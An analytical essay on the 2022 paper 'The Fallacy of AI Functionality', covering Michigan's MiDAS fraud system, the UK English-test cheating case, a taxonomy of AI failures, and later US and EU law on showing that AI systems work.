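# "The Fallacy of AI Functionality" and the demand that AI systems be shown to work

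## The 2022 paper and the assumption it attacked

*The Fallacy of AI Functionality* (2022) is a paper on AI policy by Inioluwa Deborah Raji of the University of California, Berkeley, I. Elizabeth Kumar of Brown University, Aaron Horowitz of the American Civil Liberties Union and Andrew Selbst of the University of California, Los Angeles. It appeared at the ACM Conference on Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency, a meeting on the social effects of algorithms. The four argue that many AI systems already in use do not work, and that scholars, journalists and policymakers who worry about AI tend to ask whether the systems are fair, explainable or open to misuse without first asking whether they work. They use "functionality" to mean, roughly, whether a system does the job that people sell it or use it for. They use the term "functionality assumption" for the unstated premise that it does.

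### The MiDAS case

The paper opens with Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency, which in October 2013 began using the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS) to process claims and detect fraud. The agency badly needed money. By late 2010 it owed the federal government $3.8 billion, according to de la Garza (2020), in *States' Automated Systems Are Trapping Citizens in Bureaucratic Nightmares*, and the state's auditor thought the agency might have failed to collect hundreds of millions of dollars in fraud penalties.

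According to the University of Michigan's *Built by humans. Ruled by computers* (2019), MiDAS compared a claimant's report with the former employer's. If the two disagreed about income or why the job ended, the software flagged the claimant for possible fraud and sent a questionnaire, often to an address that was years old. If the claimant didn't reply within ten days, the software entered a finding of fraud. The state then demanded the benefits back with a 400% penalty and 12% interest, and MiDAS collected the debt by intercepting tax refunds.

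Brian Russell, an electrician, supposedly received $4,300 too much. A penalty and interest raised the debt to about $22,000, which he discovered when his 2015 tax refund disappeared. The state took more than $10,000 from him over two years. He cut back on care for his diabetes, lived in a friend's basement for a time and eventually declared bankruptcy.

Raji and her co-authors put the number of false fraud flags at over 20,000, which is low. The article they cite, Charette's *Michigan's MiDAS Unemployment System*, gives more than 34,000. In *Automated Stategraft*, Kohl, a law professor who represented claimants, counts over 60,000 fraud findings up to August 2015 and 40,000 people wrongly accused. An error rate of 93% often appears beside these totals, though it does not fit them very well (40,000 out of 60,000 is two-thirds). It seems to come from an internal state review of more than 20,000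 fraud claims, which Bridge Magazine reported. At either rate, most of the fraud findings were false.

The agency switched off automatic fraud decisions in August 2015, and in 2017 the legislature required staff to make such findings themselves. Compensation took much longer. In July 2022, a month after the paper came out, the Michigan Supreme Court's *Bauserman v Unemployment Insurance Agency* (2022) held by four votes to three that claimants could seek damages from the state. The parties settled for $20 million that October, and a judge gave final approval in January 2024. About 3,200 of the 40,000 joined the class action, and their lawyer told Bridge Michigan (2024) that all of them would get back more than they had lost. Michigan Public's *Judge OKs list of people eligible for $20 million unemployment fraud settlement* (2023) reported that the settlement covered only people whose money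 the state had taken without hearing their side. Others got refunds earlier, but some got nothing. Kohl wrote in 2024 that the agency was still garnishing the wages of people who had missed the deadline to appeal. Michigan replaced its computer system in November 2026, according to Briscoe's *Michigan rolls out new unemployment system* (2026).

MiDAS made its fraud decisions using logic trees that the agency had programmed, according to Justia's *Patti Cahoo v. SAS Institute, Inc* (2023), a summary of a related federal case, so some readers may not consider it AI. Raji and colleagues deliberately use the term broadly. They cite the legal scholar Rashida Richardson's observation that many "intelligent" systems in public agencies are simple models built from hand-written rules. Calling them AI still matters, because it encourages officials to trust such systems more than they would trust a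 checklist.

### Snake oil and criti-hype

Critics had complained before 2022 that AI products did not work as advertised. Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, had popularized the phrase "snake oil" for them. *Fake AI*, a 2021 collection edited by Frederike Kaltheuner, attacked the industry's exaggerated claims about itself. Researchers had also found that published results in machine learning often failed to hold up. Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, for instance, could not reproduce published work on predicting civil wars. Raji and colleagues thought this literature had established that AI has a functionality problem but had not systematically described it.

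"The Fallacy of AI Functionality" draws in particular on Lee Vinsel, a historian of technology who coined the word "criti-hype" for criticism that repeats and depends on inflated claims about a technology. A critic who warns that an algorithm can control how people vote accepts the sales pitch about its power and objects only to the effect. Vinsel's example was research on disinformation, some of which repeated corporate talking points about the power of recommendation systems to steer what people buy and how they vote. The product of Cambridge Analytica, the political consultancy notorious for profiling voters, turned out to be "barely better than chance" at assigning people the right personality scores.

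Vinsel was writing about technology criticism in general. The 2022 paper applies his charge to AI ethics and AI policy, including the kind of work presented at the conference where the paper appeared.

### What counts as working

Functionality sounds easy to define. Raji and colleagues try three definitions, find fault with each, and give up on a precise one.

"The Fallacy of AI Functionality" calls the dictionary definition of functionality, fitness for a product's intended use, useful but incomplete, because some intended uses are impossible. Yet a product sold for an impossible task is plainly unfit for it, so the definition seems to give the right answer. Presumably the worry is that calling a product "unfit" suggests a better version could work, when for some tasks, such as reading criminality from a person's face, no version could. MiDAS shows a different weakness in the definition,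 which is that somebody has to decide what the intended use was. James Harrison, a partner at one of the vendors, told de la Garza that the software was working the way the state intended. His claim is not absurd, since the agency opened 26,882 fraud cases in 2014, more than five times the usual number, and its fund of penalties and interest grew from $3 million to more than $69 million in about a year.

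A product can meet its vendor's performance claims and still not work, because the vendor chooses the specification and may choose one too weak for the problem. Software advertised as flagging every mismatch between two sets of records can do exactly that and still be unable to tell fraud from a clerical error.

Defining functionality as meeting the expectations of everyone with a stake in the system would avoid both difficulties. "The Fallacy of AI Functionality" rejects that definition as too broad because it includes wider ethical concerns that the authors want to keep separate from performance. Claimants in Michigan, for example, expected a notice that reached them and a chance to reply, and MiDAS could have denied them both even if it had been perfectly accurate.

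"The Fallacy of AI Functionality" therefore approaches the question through failure, listing ten ways in which systems fail. It connects the list to functional safety, the engineering practice of preventing the harm that arises when a system fails to perform its function. This is a reasonable way to proceed, and it lets the paper discuss very different products together. But the list doesn't establish how much failure it takes before a system "does not work", and the paper's main argument depends on that threshold.

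### Where they find the assumption

Raji and colleagues go through the main themes of AI policy and look in each for the premise that the technology works.

"The Fallacy of AI Functionality" is harshest on policy about "trustworthy AI". The US National Institute of Standards and Technology, which writes technical standards, was at the time trying to define trustworthiness largely by how willing people are to use an AI system. The paper objects that this puts the burden on the public to trust the system, when the institution deploying it ought to earn that trust by making it reliable. The campaign to "democratize" AI, or widen access to its tools and data, also assumes that the tools work, since wider access is a benefit only if they do. Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, a global campaign sought to relax oversight of data sharing so that more people could build AI tools against the disease.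 Critics raised concerns about privacy, cybersecurity and discrimination, but for some time nobody tested whether the tools were useful. Later studies found them unsuitable for clinical use.

Work on misuse assumes that a tool works well enough to be worth misusing. "The Fallacy of AI Functionality" gives the example of the fear that malicious actors would use large language models, the technology behind chatbots, to flood the internet with realistic misinformation. The authors grant that such threats are credible but complain that they drew attention away from the more mundane hazard of companies releasing a model before it was ready. They also classify worries about losing control of a very intelligent system as concerns about misuse.

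Fairness is the most instructive case because the assumption has become part of a routine procedure. Audits of AI hiring tools mainly check the "four-fifths rule", a rule of thumb from US employment practice that the selection rate for a protected group should be at least 80% of the rate for the group with the highest rate. If a tool passes 50 of every 100 men, it should pass at least 40 of every 100 women. The audits rarely mention whether the tool's scores predict job performance. A program that selected applicants by coin toss would easily pass, given enough applicants. The audits usually lack a check of construct validity, which is whether a measurement or prediction captures what it is supposed to capture. Similarly, much technical research on fairness studies how to trade accuracy against fairness, and so assumes that the model was accurate, or at least useful, before anyone adjusted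 it.

"The Fallacy of AI Functionality" treats explainability more carefully. Engineers want explanations so they can find bugs, and people who contest a decision may want them to show that the system got it wrong. Both purposes directly concern whether the system works. But some advocates want explanations so that consumers can learn how to improve their chances next time, and even a clear explanation of how to raise a score is useless if the score doesn't reflect anything real.

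"The Fallacy of AI Functionality" argues that policymakers sometimes consider functionality but seldom give it the weight they give to other problems. It acknowledges exceptions. The Food and Drug Administration's guidance on AI in medical software strongly emphasizes performance and does not take it for granted. The European Union's AI Act, still a draft in 2022, would require providers of high-risk systems to establish safety and performance before going to market, though the paper says the draft was mainly concerned with other issues, such as manipulative systems and social scoring.

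"The Fallacy of AI Functionality" relies on a reading of selected guidelines and papers, and does not sample the literature or count how often the assumption occurs. The nearest thing to a count is a survey of AI ethics guidelines by Anna Jobin and colleagues. On the paper's account, few of those guidelines acknowledge that AI might not work as advertised, and only one explicitly suggests making sure that it meets the public's expectations. That is suggestive but weak evidence, because someone who writes about bias in hiring tools may leave out validity because it is a different specialist's job or because another law already covers it. The hiring audits are better evidence, since an employer may take a passed audit as a reason to go ahead. I think this is enough to conclude that the assumption was common in 2022, but not to say how common.

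### The central argument

People may reasonably disagree about whether a working product's benefits outweigh its drawbacks, but a product that does not work has no benefits to weigh and "does not deserve its spot on the market". Raji and colleagues therefore put functionality first. They add that people can argue for years about whether a system is just, while its error rate is usually easier to measure and harder to deny. They also expect existing law on defective products and false advertising to apply more readily once critics describe the problem as a product failure.

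The argument is sound for a product that does nothing useful for anyone, but many systems are at least partly useful. MiDAS, for example, also tracked case files and handled ordinary claims. To fix it, the state switched off only the automatic fraud decisions and kept the rest running, with people checking the output. Kohl thinks the rest was bad too and blames it for continuing trouble with claims. Still, whether MiDAS worked depends on which part is being judged. Other systems work only for some people. "The Fallacy of AI Functionality" itself mentions facial recognition tools that fail on darker-skinned women. A city deciding whether to buy such a tool has to ask how large the gap in accuracy is, what the tool is for and what happens to people it misidentifies.

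Deciding whether a system works then requires weighing harms and benefits again, because the tolerable error rate depends on the consequences of an error. A fraud detector that is wrong half the time might be a sensible way to choose which files a human investigator reads first, but using it to seize tax refunds would be indefensible. No measurement settles what error rate is tolerable. "The Fallacy of AI Functionality" acknowledges that stakeholders expect different things of a product and that people can contest those expectations, but it does not apply this point to its own division between products that work and products that do not.

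MiDAS also complicates the idea that functionality comes before other ethical questions. The Michigan Supreme Court allowed the claim for damages because the claimants alleged that the state had taken their property without proper notice or a hearing. It did not need to decide whether the software was accurate, which can be read as support for the paper's view that this question is neglected. But the failure also came to light through hearings. According to de la Garza, lawyers who contested individual cases found that the state often had no evidence for its accusations, which led them to suspect the system. Without a way to challenge decisions, it is hard to see how anyone outside the agency would have learned that the decisions were wrong.

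A more modest version of the argument survives these objections. Whoever wants to deploy a system should first show what it does, for whom and how often it fails. Until then, nobody should count any benefits from it when weighing whether to use it. This version doesn't require a sharp line between working and broken products, and it fits the paper's closing demand that developers adequately assess and communicate functionality before mass deployment. Under it, Michigan would have had to check a sample of fraud findings against the facts before using the software to collect money. Most of the findings were false, so even a small sample would probably have revealed the problem.

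## The taxonomy of failures, drawn from incidents of 2012 to 2021

Raji and colleagues built their list of failures largely from reported incidents. They started with the AI, Algorithmic and Automation Incident and Controversy Repository, a spreadsheet of more than 800 cases crowdsourced from journalism professionals. They kept a case if somebody had claimed the technology was AI, machine learning or "data-driven", and if the reported harm came from a failure of the technology. That left 283 cases from 2012 to 2021. The team labeled each one with the element that had failed or the cause of the failure, met to merge and regroup the labels, and repeated the process until they had ten types of failure in four families.

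"The Fallacy of AI Functionality" focuses on how the software or device itself was connected to the failure. It excludes what it calls "meta" failures, in which something in the surrounding environment or infrastructure did harm through the technology. Its examples of each type are well-known cases from the press and the research literature, and are not necessarily among the 283 incidents.

### Impossible tasks

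Some products fail because their task is "conceptually impossible", meaning that nothing in the observable data could plausibly reveal what the product claims to predict. The paper's main example is software that claims to detect criminality from faces. In 2020 researchers at Harrisburg University announced a paper that claimed to do this "with no racial bias". The Coalition for Critical Technology replied in an open letter that the only plausible link between appearance and a propensity to crime is the bias in the category of "criminality" itself. If police and courts treat people of a certain appearance more harshly, a program may learn to predict who gets convicted, but that isn't evidence that it can detect a propensity to crime.

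A task is "practically impossible" when the target makes sense but nobody has data that measure it properly. Raji and colleagues put many predictive policing tools in this category. These tools forecast where crimes will happen or who will be involved, which would require accurate records of when and where crimes occur, and they argue that such records do not exist and never will. Victims report some crimes more readily than others, police find more crime where they look for it, and some records date from periods of unlawful policing.

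This argument is convincing for drug possession, where the records depend heavily on where police search, but less so for car theft, which owners have good reason to report. No prediction task has perfect data, so "impossible" must mean that the errors are too large or too lopsided for the purpose, which is a matter of degree. "The Fallacy of AI Functionality" calls the tools only "arguably" impossible, and it accepts that a task may be impossible for one set of developers and feasible for another. Medical records in the United States, for instance, are fragmented and organized around billing. IBM ran into such problems when it tried to support cancer care, and one of its projects used synthetic patients and produced "unsafe and incorrect" treatment recommendations.

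### The English-test case

Engineering failures come from developers' choices. In a design failure, the specification is wrong for the job, for instance because it puts catching offenders ahead of protecting the innocent. The paper's example is a British hunt for exam cheats, for which there are fairly detailed official figures.

In February 2014 the BBC program *Panorama* showed organized cheating at two centers that ran an English exam for Educational Testing Service (ETS), an American non-profit. Fluent speakers were taking the speaking test for foreign students, who needed such exams for their visas. ETS ran voice recognition software over its recordings to find voices that appeared under more than one name. Two trained listeners then checked each match independently, according to *Investigation into the response to cheating in English language tests* (2019), by the National Audit Office,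 Britain's public spending watchdog. They rejected 42% of the matches. Of roughly 58,459 British tests, ETS ruled 33,663 (58%) "invalid", meaning that it saw clear evidence of cheating, called 22,476 "questionable" and cleared only 2,222. The Home Office, the ministry in charge of immigration, began canceling the visas of people with invalid results.

Raji and colleagues report that experts' estimates of the error rate ranged from 1% to 30%, but this range mixes different quantities. If it were the share of "invalid" rulings that were wrong, between 340 and 10,100 people would have faced false accusations, counting one person per test.

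The 30% comes from an expert whom the National Union of Students commissioned in 2015. He suggested that the software could have miscategorized between 1% and 20% of recordings, and that human listeners typically made errors in up to 30% of cases. A false accusation generally required both the software and the listeners to be wrong, and he estimated that at most about 2,000 people were affected. He presumably multiplied his two worst rates, since 30% of 20% is 6%, and 6% of 33,663 is 2,020. The 1% comes from an expert whom the Home Office hired in 2016. He thought the true rate was well below 1%, which would mean fewer than 350 people. Neither expert suggested a number close to 10,000.

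Neither estimate is reliable. Multiplying the rates assumes that the listeners' mistakes were independent of the software's, but two voices similar enough to fool the software might well fool a person too. The Home Office's expert took a 2% error rate from a pilot on a different ETS exam and reasoned that the listeners must have lowered it, because they had rejected so many matches. But the rejections could also mean that the software's error rate on this exam was much higher than 2%. According to the National Audit Office, neither man knew which software ETS had used or how well its listeners performed.

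Even a reliable error rate would not be enough to calculate the number of false accusations, which also depends on how many candidates were honest. A method that wrongly flags 2% of honest candidates will accuse 1,000 people if 50,000 were honest, and 200 if 10,000 were. ETS could have measured the error rate by first testing its method on recordings of people whose identity it had verified, but it ran no pilot for this exam and used no control group.

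There was certainly a lot of cheating. About 92% of the invalid tests had scores that indicated a fluent speaker, and courts had convicted 25 people of organized fraud by the time of the audit. But 100 of the supposed stand-ins scored below the level that Britain requires of students, which would be unusual for people hired to pass. By March 2019 the government had forcibly removed about 2,500 people who had taken the exam, and some 7,200 had left voluntarily, though not necessarily because of the accusations.

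Appeal outcomes do not measure the error rate either. Raji and colleagues note that only 3,600 of 12,500 appeals succeeded, while the National Audit Office puts the success rate at about 40% of appeals heard in court. Most people had to appeal on human rights grounds, such as the right to family life, so they could win or lose for reasons unrelated to the exam. The Home Office analyzed only the first 385 cases it lost. In 17% of them the person proved their innocence, and in another 57% the government failed to prove cheating.

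This may not have been a design failure. Raji and her co-authors admit they cannot be sure that anyone tuned the software to catch cheats at the expense of honest candidates. Much of the auditors' criticism was of the Home Office, which canceled visas for two years before it asked an expert about the evidence. In 2014 it had sent five civil servants to ETS, none with expertise in the technology. One student had bank records placing him in London on the day the Home Office said he took the test in Leicester. He learned that this didn't count as evidence of innocence, because he could have used a stand-in. More accurate software would have led to fewer false accusations, but anyone still falsely accused would have had the same trouble clearing their name.

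### Implementation and missing safeguards

Developers can also carry out a reasonable plan badly. In 2011 Idaho set out to build a formula for capping the help that people with developmental and intellectual disabilities received under Medicaid, the public health insurance program. Some recipients suddenly lost much of their allowance. When the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) of Idaho asked how the state had calculated the new limits, officials called the method a trade secret, but a class action forced them to disclose it. The formula's developers had relied on historical records so full of errors and nonsense that they had to throw out two-thirds before they began. Raji and colleagues classify this as an implementation failure because the team went ahead with such poor data.

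Insufficient testing belongs under the same heading. The paper cites a review by Nagendran and colleagues of studies that compared image-reading AI with expert clinicians. Of the 91 studies, only 10 were randomized trials. The other 81 compared the AI with a median of four experts, and more than 90% of those 81 studies did not make their data and code fully available.

Hundreds of hospitals were already using a model from Epic, a maker of medical records software, to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, when Wong and colleagues tested it independently. They found it poorly calibrated, meaning that its risk estimates did not match how often patients developed sepsis. If a well-calibrated model gives each of 100 patients a 20% risk, about 20 of them should develop it. When the estimates are off, a hospital that sends a doctor to every patient above a certain score may get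 far more alarms than it planned for, or miss patients it meant to catch. "The Fallacy of AI Functionality" concludes that the testing before release may have been insufficient.

Engineers can sometimes foresee a failure that they can't prevent but could keep from hurting anyone. Nest Labs sold a smoke and carbon monoxide alarm that users could silence with a wave of the hand. The company recalled it in 2014 after finding in tests that other movements might also switch it off. No sensor recognizes a wave perfectly, so the alarm needed another safeguard against accidental silencing. Raji and colleagues call this a missing safety feature. They apply the same label to self-driving cars that did not warn drivers to keep their hands on the wheel, and to benefit systems without a working appeals process. In Idaho, officials who heard appeals thought they had neither the authority nor the expertise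 to question the formula's results.

### Failures after release

Other systems seem to work until they meet conditions their developers did not test, which the paper calls a robustness issue. When someone asked Google what to do during a seizure, a language model in the search engine presented a list of things *not* to do as the answer, because it could not handle the negation. Similarly, developers often test image recognition models on artificially distorted pictures, but models that pass may still fail when the lighting or pose changes.

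An adversary can also cause a failure deliberately, for instance by wearing a 3D-printed mask to fool a face detector. The paper expresses reservations about some of the research on such attacks, which critics have faulted for studying attacks that real adversaries are unlikely to try.

Users can break a system without meaning to. Las Vegas police used "non-suitable" photographs in almost half of their facial recognition searches in one year, greatly raising the risk of identifying the wrong person. Other departments uploaded sketches, or photographs of celebrities. Raji and colleagues classify such misuse as an "unanticipated interaction" and hold the designers partly responsible. Software can reject a blurred photograph or at least display a warning, and they argue that a product without such measures does not function properly. That seems fair when the misuse is easy to predict, but less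 so when a department ignores a clear warning.

### Communication failures

The last family covers false or overstated claims that companies and researchers make about their products. ScaleFactor, a startup, raised money on the promise that its AI could replace accountants for small businesses. Former employees said that dozens of accountants in Texas and the Philippines did most of the work by hand. Some customers received books full of errors and had to hire accountants again. In a subtler case, Microsoft announced in 2018 that its software translated Chinese news into English as accurately as people did. Outside researchers found that the claim did not hold when they compared whole documents or used expert translators as the standard.

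A company can also misrepresent a product by selling it for a purpose it does not reliably serve. Amazon's Rekognition compares faces and gives each possible match a confidence score. The user sets the threshold for a match, and a lower threshold yields more matches, including more false ones. In 2018 the ACLU of Northern California used the default setting to compare members of Congress with a database of mugshots, and the software wrongly matched 28 of the members. A disproportionate share of the 28 were people of color. Amazon objected that police should use a threshold of 95% or 99%. But according to Raji and colleagues, Amazon had promoted the service with thresholds of 80% or 85%, and had left the stricter advice in manuals that customers did not read. At least one police client didn't know it needed to change the default.

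Amazon's defense may well be correct about the software, which might have produced few or no false matches at a 99% threshold. But it is a poor defense of the product, because the police were using the software at the settings Amazon had promoted.

### What the cases can show

"The Fallacy of AI Functionality" uses cases chosen because something had gone wrong, so they show that AI systems fail in many ways but not how common failure is. The figure of 283 out of 800 is not a failure rate, because the repository collects incidents and controversies and so leaves out systems that work without incident. It also leaves out failures that nobody noticed, and there may be many.

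Raji and colleagues nonetheless write that deployed AI systems "often do not work" and describe a market "saturated with dysfunctional" products. Supporting those claims would require a sample of products chosen without knowing how they had turned out, such as every prediction tool that one state's agencies bought in a given year. The review of medical imaging studies comes closer because it did not select studies for bad results, but it measured the quality of the evidence, not whether the products worked. The 283 cases do support a weaker claim, which is enough for the argument against the functionality assumption. Failures have occurred in policing, medicine, welfare and consumer goods, so it is unsafe to assume that a product in any of these fields works.

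The paper also says that the number of points of failure shows the scope of the problem. This is a weak argument, because the number depends on how finely the paper divides them. The types also overlap. Idaho's formula appears under both implementation and missing safety features. IBM's cancer products appear both as a practically impossible task and as a misrepresented capability, because IBM made exaggerated claims when selling them. This overlap would be a serious problem for anyone counting failures by type, which the paper does not attempt, but it matters little in a checklist for developers or investigators, because accidents usually have several causes. An international report on AI safety has since used the taxonomy.

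The decision in "The Fallacy of AI Functionality" to set aside failures of the surrounding institution is harder to defend, and the paper does not follow it consistently. It discusses a missing appeals process, which is a fault in an agency, and quotes accident investigators who blamed a company's "inadequate safety culture" for a fatal crash.

An incident from 2026 shows how much the restriction can leave out. That spring, during the war with Iran, an intelligence report circulated in the US military that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons program. Lillis and Cohen (2026) revealed the episode for CNN that September in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*. As Schuler (2026) summarizes their account in *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports*, an analyst at Special Operations Command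 had asked an AI chatbot about intelligence related to the ship's manifest. The chatbot combined public information with classified intercepts and misidentified the cargo. The analyst then used AI again to write up this conclusion in the usual format for intelligence reports. Armed personnel were preparing to board, and aircraft were already in the air, when officials looked more closely at the underlying intelligence and called the operation off.

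The story relies on four anonymous sources, one of whom said the report "almost started a war". The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026) says US Central Command, which runs American operations in the region, did not immediately comment. CNN could not find out what the ship was really carrying.

The chatbot's mistake fits the taxonomy well enough, perhaps as a robustness issue or an unanticipated interaction. But it became dangerous only when the analyst believed it and passed it on in a format that readers associated with ordinary, checked intelligence. Schuler adds that the military and intelligence agencies had no single standard for verifying AI output. The taxonomy's nearest heading is communication failure, but its examples concern companies and public agencies that oversell a product. Here the user, probably unintentionally, hid the product's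 role from the people who had to act on its output.

"The Fallacy of AI Functionality" concentrates on the technology because it aims to rebut the belief that AI works, and because a critic who defines bad management loosely enough can blame it for almost any accident. For preventing harm, however, the analyst's trust in the chatbot mattered as much as the chatbot's error. A more accurate chatbot would have been less likely to make this mistake. Checking the claim against the original intelligence before anyone circulated the report would have caught it, but officials did so only once the operation was under way.

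## Showing that a system works before release, from the 2022 proposals to the law of 2026

Raji and colleagues conclude that developers should adequately assess whether a system functions and communicate what they find, which they call "a minimum requirement for mass deployment". They do not specify how much evidence is adequate or who should judge it. They write, "Where AI doesn't work, suddenly regulatory authority is easy to find," and list existing legal and organizational tools.

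Most of that authority applies only once a product is on sale. It can encourage testing by making failure expensive, but it does not require proof in advance that the product works.

### False claims

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer protection agency, enforces a ban on unfair and deceptive business practices. To establish deception, it must show that a company made a misleading claim that mattered to customers. It doesn't have to show that the company meant to mislead anyone, or that anyone believed the claim. A practice is unfair if it is likely to cause substantial injury that consumers can't reasonably avoid and that isn't outweighed by the practice's benefits. That last condition should be easy to establish for a product that does nothing useful, although the FTC's power over unfairness is more controversial than its power over deception.

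In April 2025 the FTC brought a clear case of deception against Workado, which had advertised a tool for detecting AI-written text as 98% accurate. According to the agency, independent testing found that the tool was 53% accurate on general-purpose writing, when a coin toss would get about 50%. The underlying model's training suited it only to academic text.

The FTC's final order forbids Workado from making claims about how well its detectors work unless it already has "competent and reliable evidence" for them. This comes close to the 2022 demand, but it binds only one company, and Workado could comply by making no claims about accuracy. It is also unclear what evidence would be enough. In a 2025 note to clients, *FTC Cracks Down on AI Model's AI Detection Claims*, the law firm Crowell & Moring described the standards as still developing and expected them to require information about a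 model's training and testing.

Another case, which ended in August 2026, involved Cox Media Group and two smaller marketing firms. They had sold a service called "Active Listening", which supposedly used AI to pick up conversations near people's smart devices and target local advertisements based on them. The FTC alleged that the service used no voice data and that the firms were reselling email lists from data brokers at a large markup. It also alleged that the advertisements did not reliably reach the right areas. The three firms agreed to pay $930,000, which will go to Cox's customers. The final orders last 20 years, according to PPC Land, a marketing news site.

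Many people already believed that their phones eavesdropped on them to choose advertisements. Advertising Law Updates' *The FTC's "Active Listening" Settlements* attributes this belief partly to the technology industry's habit of marketing itself as omniscient. A critic who attacked Active Listening as surveillance would have been repeating a false sales pitch, which is what Vinsel meant by criti-hype. But the critic would still have had grounds to object. The firms claimed that consumers had opted in, when people had at most clicked through an app's terms of service, and the FTC said that a working version would also have broken the law. The businesses that bought the service lost out because it did not work, though the people it was supposed to overhear were better off.

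In July 2026 the FTC proposed a policy statement on AI accuracy that was mostly about ideological distortion. It argued that companies may be deceiving customers if they distort a system's outputs for undisclosed ideological reasons, and that Colorado's AI law appears to push companies into doing so. According to the law firm Spencer Fane, mistakes caused by technical limits would not in themselves be violations, but understating how often a system makes them could be. The digital rights group EFF (2026) urged the agency to withdraw the proposal, partly on the grounds that it would violate the First Amendment by making the FTC the judge of which AI outputs are accurate enough. That objection is much weaker in a case like Workado's, where the company had stated an accuracy figure for its own product that could be tested.

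### Injuries and other losses

In US product liability law, a person injured by a defective product can sue its maker or seller, even if someone else bought it. The claimant must show that a defect made the product unsafe and caused the injury. Software has fit this law poorly because courts had not settled whether it counts as a "product", and they tended to treat the losses it caused as purely economic, which is a matter for contract law. The legal scholar Bryan Choi identified a deeper difficulty, which is that no amount of testing can guarantee that complex software is free of bugs, so it is hard for a court to say how much testing would have been reasonable.

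Raji and colleagues reply that they mean failures of basic function, not obscure bugs. They cite the "malfunction doctrine", which lets a court infer a defect from circumstantial evidence when a product fails to perform its obvious function.

They also wrote that defective software had never led to a product liability verdict. This was probably too strong even in 2022, since an Oklahoma jury had found against Toyota in 2013 after hearing expert evidence about faulty throttle software. A much larger verdict came in August 2025, over a 2019 crash in Key Largo, Florida. George McGee was driving a Tesla with Autopilot, the company's driver-assistance software, and bent down to look for a phone he had dropped. The car went through an intersection at about 62 mph and hit a parked SUV. It killed Naibel Benavides Leon, who was standing beside the SUV, and severely injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

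The jury found Tesla 33% responsible, according to Insurance Journal (2026), and awarded $42.6 million in compensation and $200 million in punitive damages. Fortune (2025) reported that Tesla had refused to settle for $60 million. Tesla argued that McGee alone was to blame and that the car was not defective, but the judge upheld the verdict in February 2026. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026), which lists Tesla's appeal as pending, has asked the appeals court to reject what it sees as a new duty to fit cars with non-standard features. So the dispute seems to be at least partly about a missing safety feature, not only about whether Autopilot worked as Tesla had designed it to.

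The verdict may not help people harmed by other kinds of AI. Raji and her co-authors had already expected courts to have little trouble applying product liability to software inside a physical product. But a tenant-screening program isn't built into a car or any other physical product, and losing an apartment because of a false arrest record is not the kind of injury that product liability usually covers.

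The European Union has settled part of the question with its new Product Liability Directive, Directive (EU) 2024/2853. The directive treats software, including AI, as a product and covers products that go on the market after December 9, 2026. If a claimant shows that an obvious malfunction in ordinary use caused the damage, the court must presume that the product was defective. But the directive only compensates people for death, injury, damaged property and lost data, so someone who lost money, as most MiDAS claimants did, would need another legal basis for a claim.

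Contract law mainly protects buyers. A sale of goods in the US normally carries an implied warranty that the goods are fit for their ordinary purpose. If the seller knows that the buyer is relying on its judgment to meet a particular need, the goods must be fit for that need too. The buyer only has to show that the product fell short, but can usually recover no more than roughly the price. A warranty claim would be more useful to an agency that bought a bad fraud detector than to the people accused of fraud because of it.

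Fraud can bring punitive damages and even criminal penalties, but the victim must prove that the seller knowingly misrepresented the product and that the victim relied on the claim in good faith. Raji and colleagues concede that none of their examples clearly meets this standard. Even when buyers do not have to prove intent, a large group can have trouble showing that a claim reached them all. Tesla customers are suing over the company's promises about self-driving, and Tesla argues that there is no evidence they all saw the disputed statement, according to Law360's *Tesla Asks 9th Circ. To Decertify 'Full Self-Driving' Ad Class*.

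Raji and colleagues expect discrimination cases to become easier as well. A hiring tool with unequal effects on different groups has to predict what the employer wants adequately, so an employer whose tool lacks construct validity should lose. However, a US employer normally has to defend a test's validity only after a claimant has shown that its effects are unequal. An employer using the coin-toss program, which passes the four-fifths rule, would probably never have to defend its validity. In April 2025 President Trump also ordered federal agencies to give such cases low priority, which left them mainly to private claimants and the states.

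Due process law forbids the government to make arbitrary decisions, and a system that doesn't work gives no sound basis for a decision. A due process claim seems the most natural route for people like the Michigan claimants, although their case shows that a court may never decide whether the system was accurate.

### Testing before release

Raji and colleagues look to engineering for ways to test systems in advance. Aerospace companies use a procedure called failure modes, effects and diagnostic analysis, in which engineers list how each part of a system could fail, what would follow and whether anyone would notice. Engineers analyzing MiDAS this way would have had to ask what happens when a questionnaire goes to an old address, and found that nothing in the process reveals the mistake.

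Raji and her co-authors consider internal reviews far from adequate on their own, because a company has an interest in approving its own product and rarely has to publish the results. They also suggest certification, modeled on the functional safety standards for cars and aircraft, and procurement rules that make performance a condition of purchase. Procurement looks especially promising for public agencies. As the customer, Michigan could have refused to pay until someone showed a low error rate on real cases.

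Official guidance has moved toward the paper's position. In 2023 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, whose earlier approach the paper had criticized, published a framework that made validity and reliability a foundation of trustworthiness. It called for developers to demonstrate both before deployment. Mukundan, Gupta and Banerjee (2026) note in *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* that the framework is voluntary.

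The EU's AI Act goes further by requiring "high-risk" systems, such as those used in hiring, to achieve an "appropriate" level of accuracy and to perform consistently throughout their life. Providers must state in the instructions for use the level of accuracy and the metric they used, according to the European Commission's *Article 15*. These requirements cover both parts of the 2022 demand, assessment and communication.

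But the accuracy rules are not yet in force. They were due to apply to most high-risk systems from August 2, 2026. Six days before that, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) took effect and postponed them to December 2, 2027 for standalone systems and August 2, 2028 for AI inside other regulated products, according to Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved*. The Council of the EU cited delays in preparing the technical standards that would help companies comply. This is a reasonable excuse, since a company that has to reach an "appropriate" accuracy needs to know what that means for its product. The word "adequate" in the 2022 proposal needs the same kind of detail.

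The postponement did not affect the Act's outright bans, according to the law firm Steptoe. One of them prohibits AI that infers people's emotions from biometric data at work or in schools, and the Act cites scientific doubts about whether such systems can work. The legislators came close to declaring a task impossible, as the 2022 taxonomy does. But they made exceptions for medical and safety uses, so doubts about the science can't have been their only reason for the ban.

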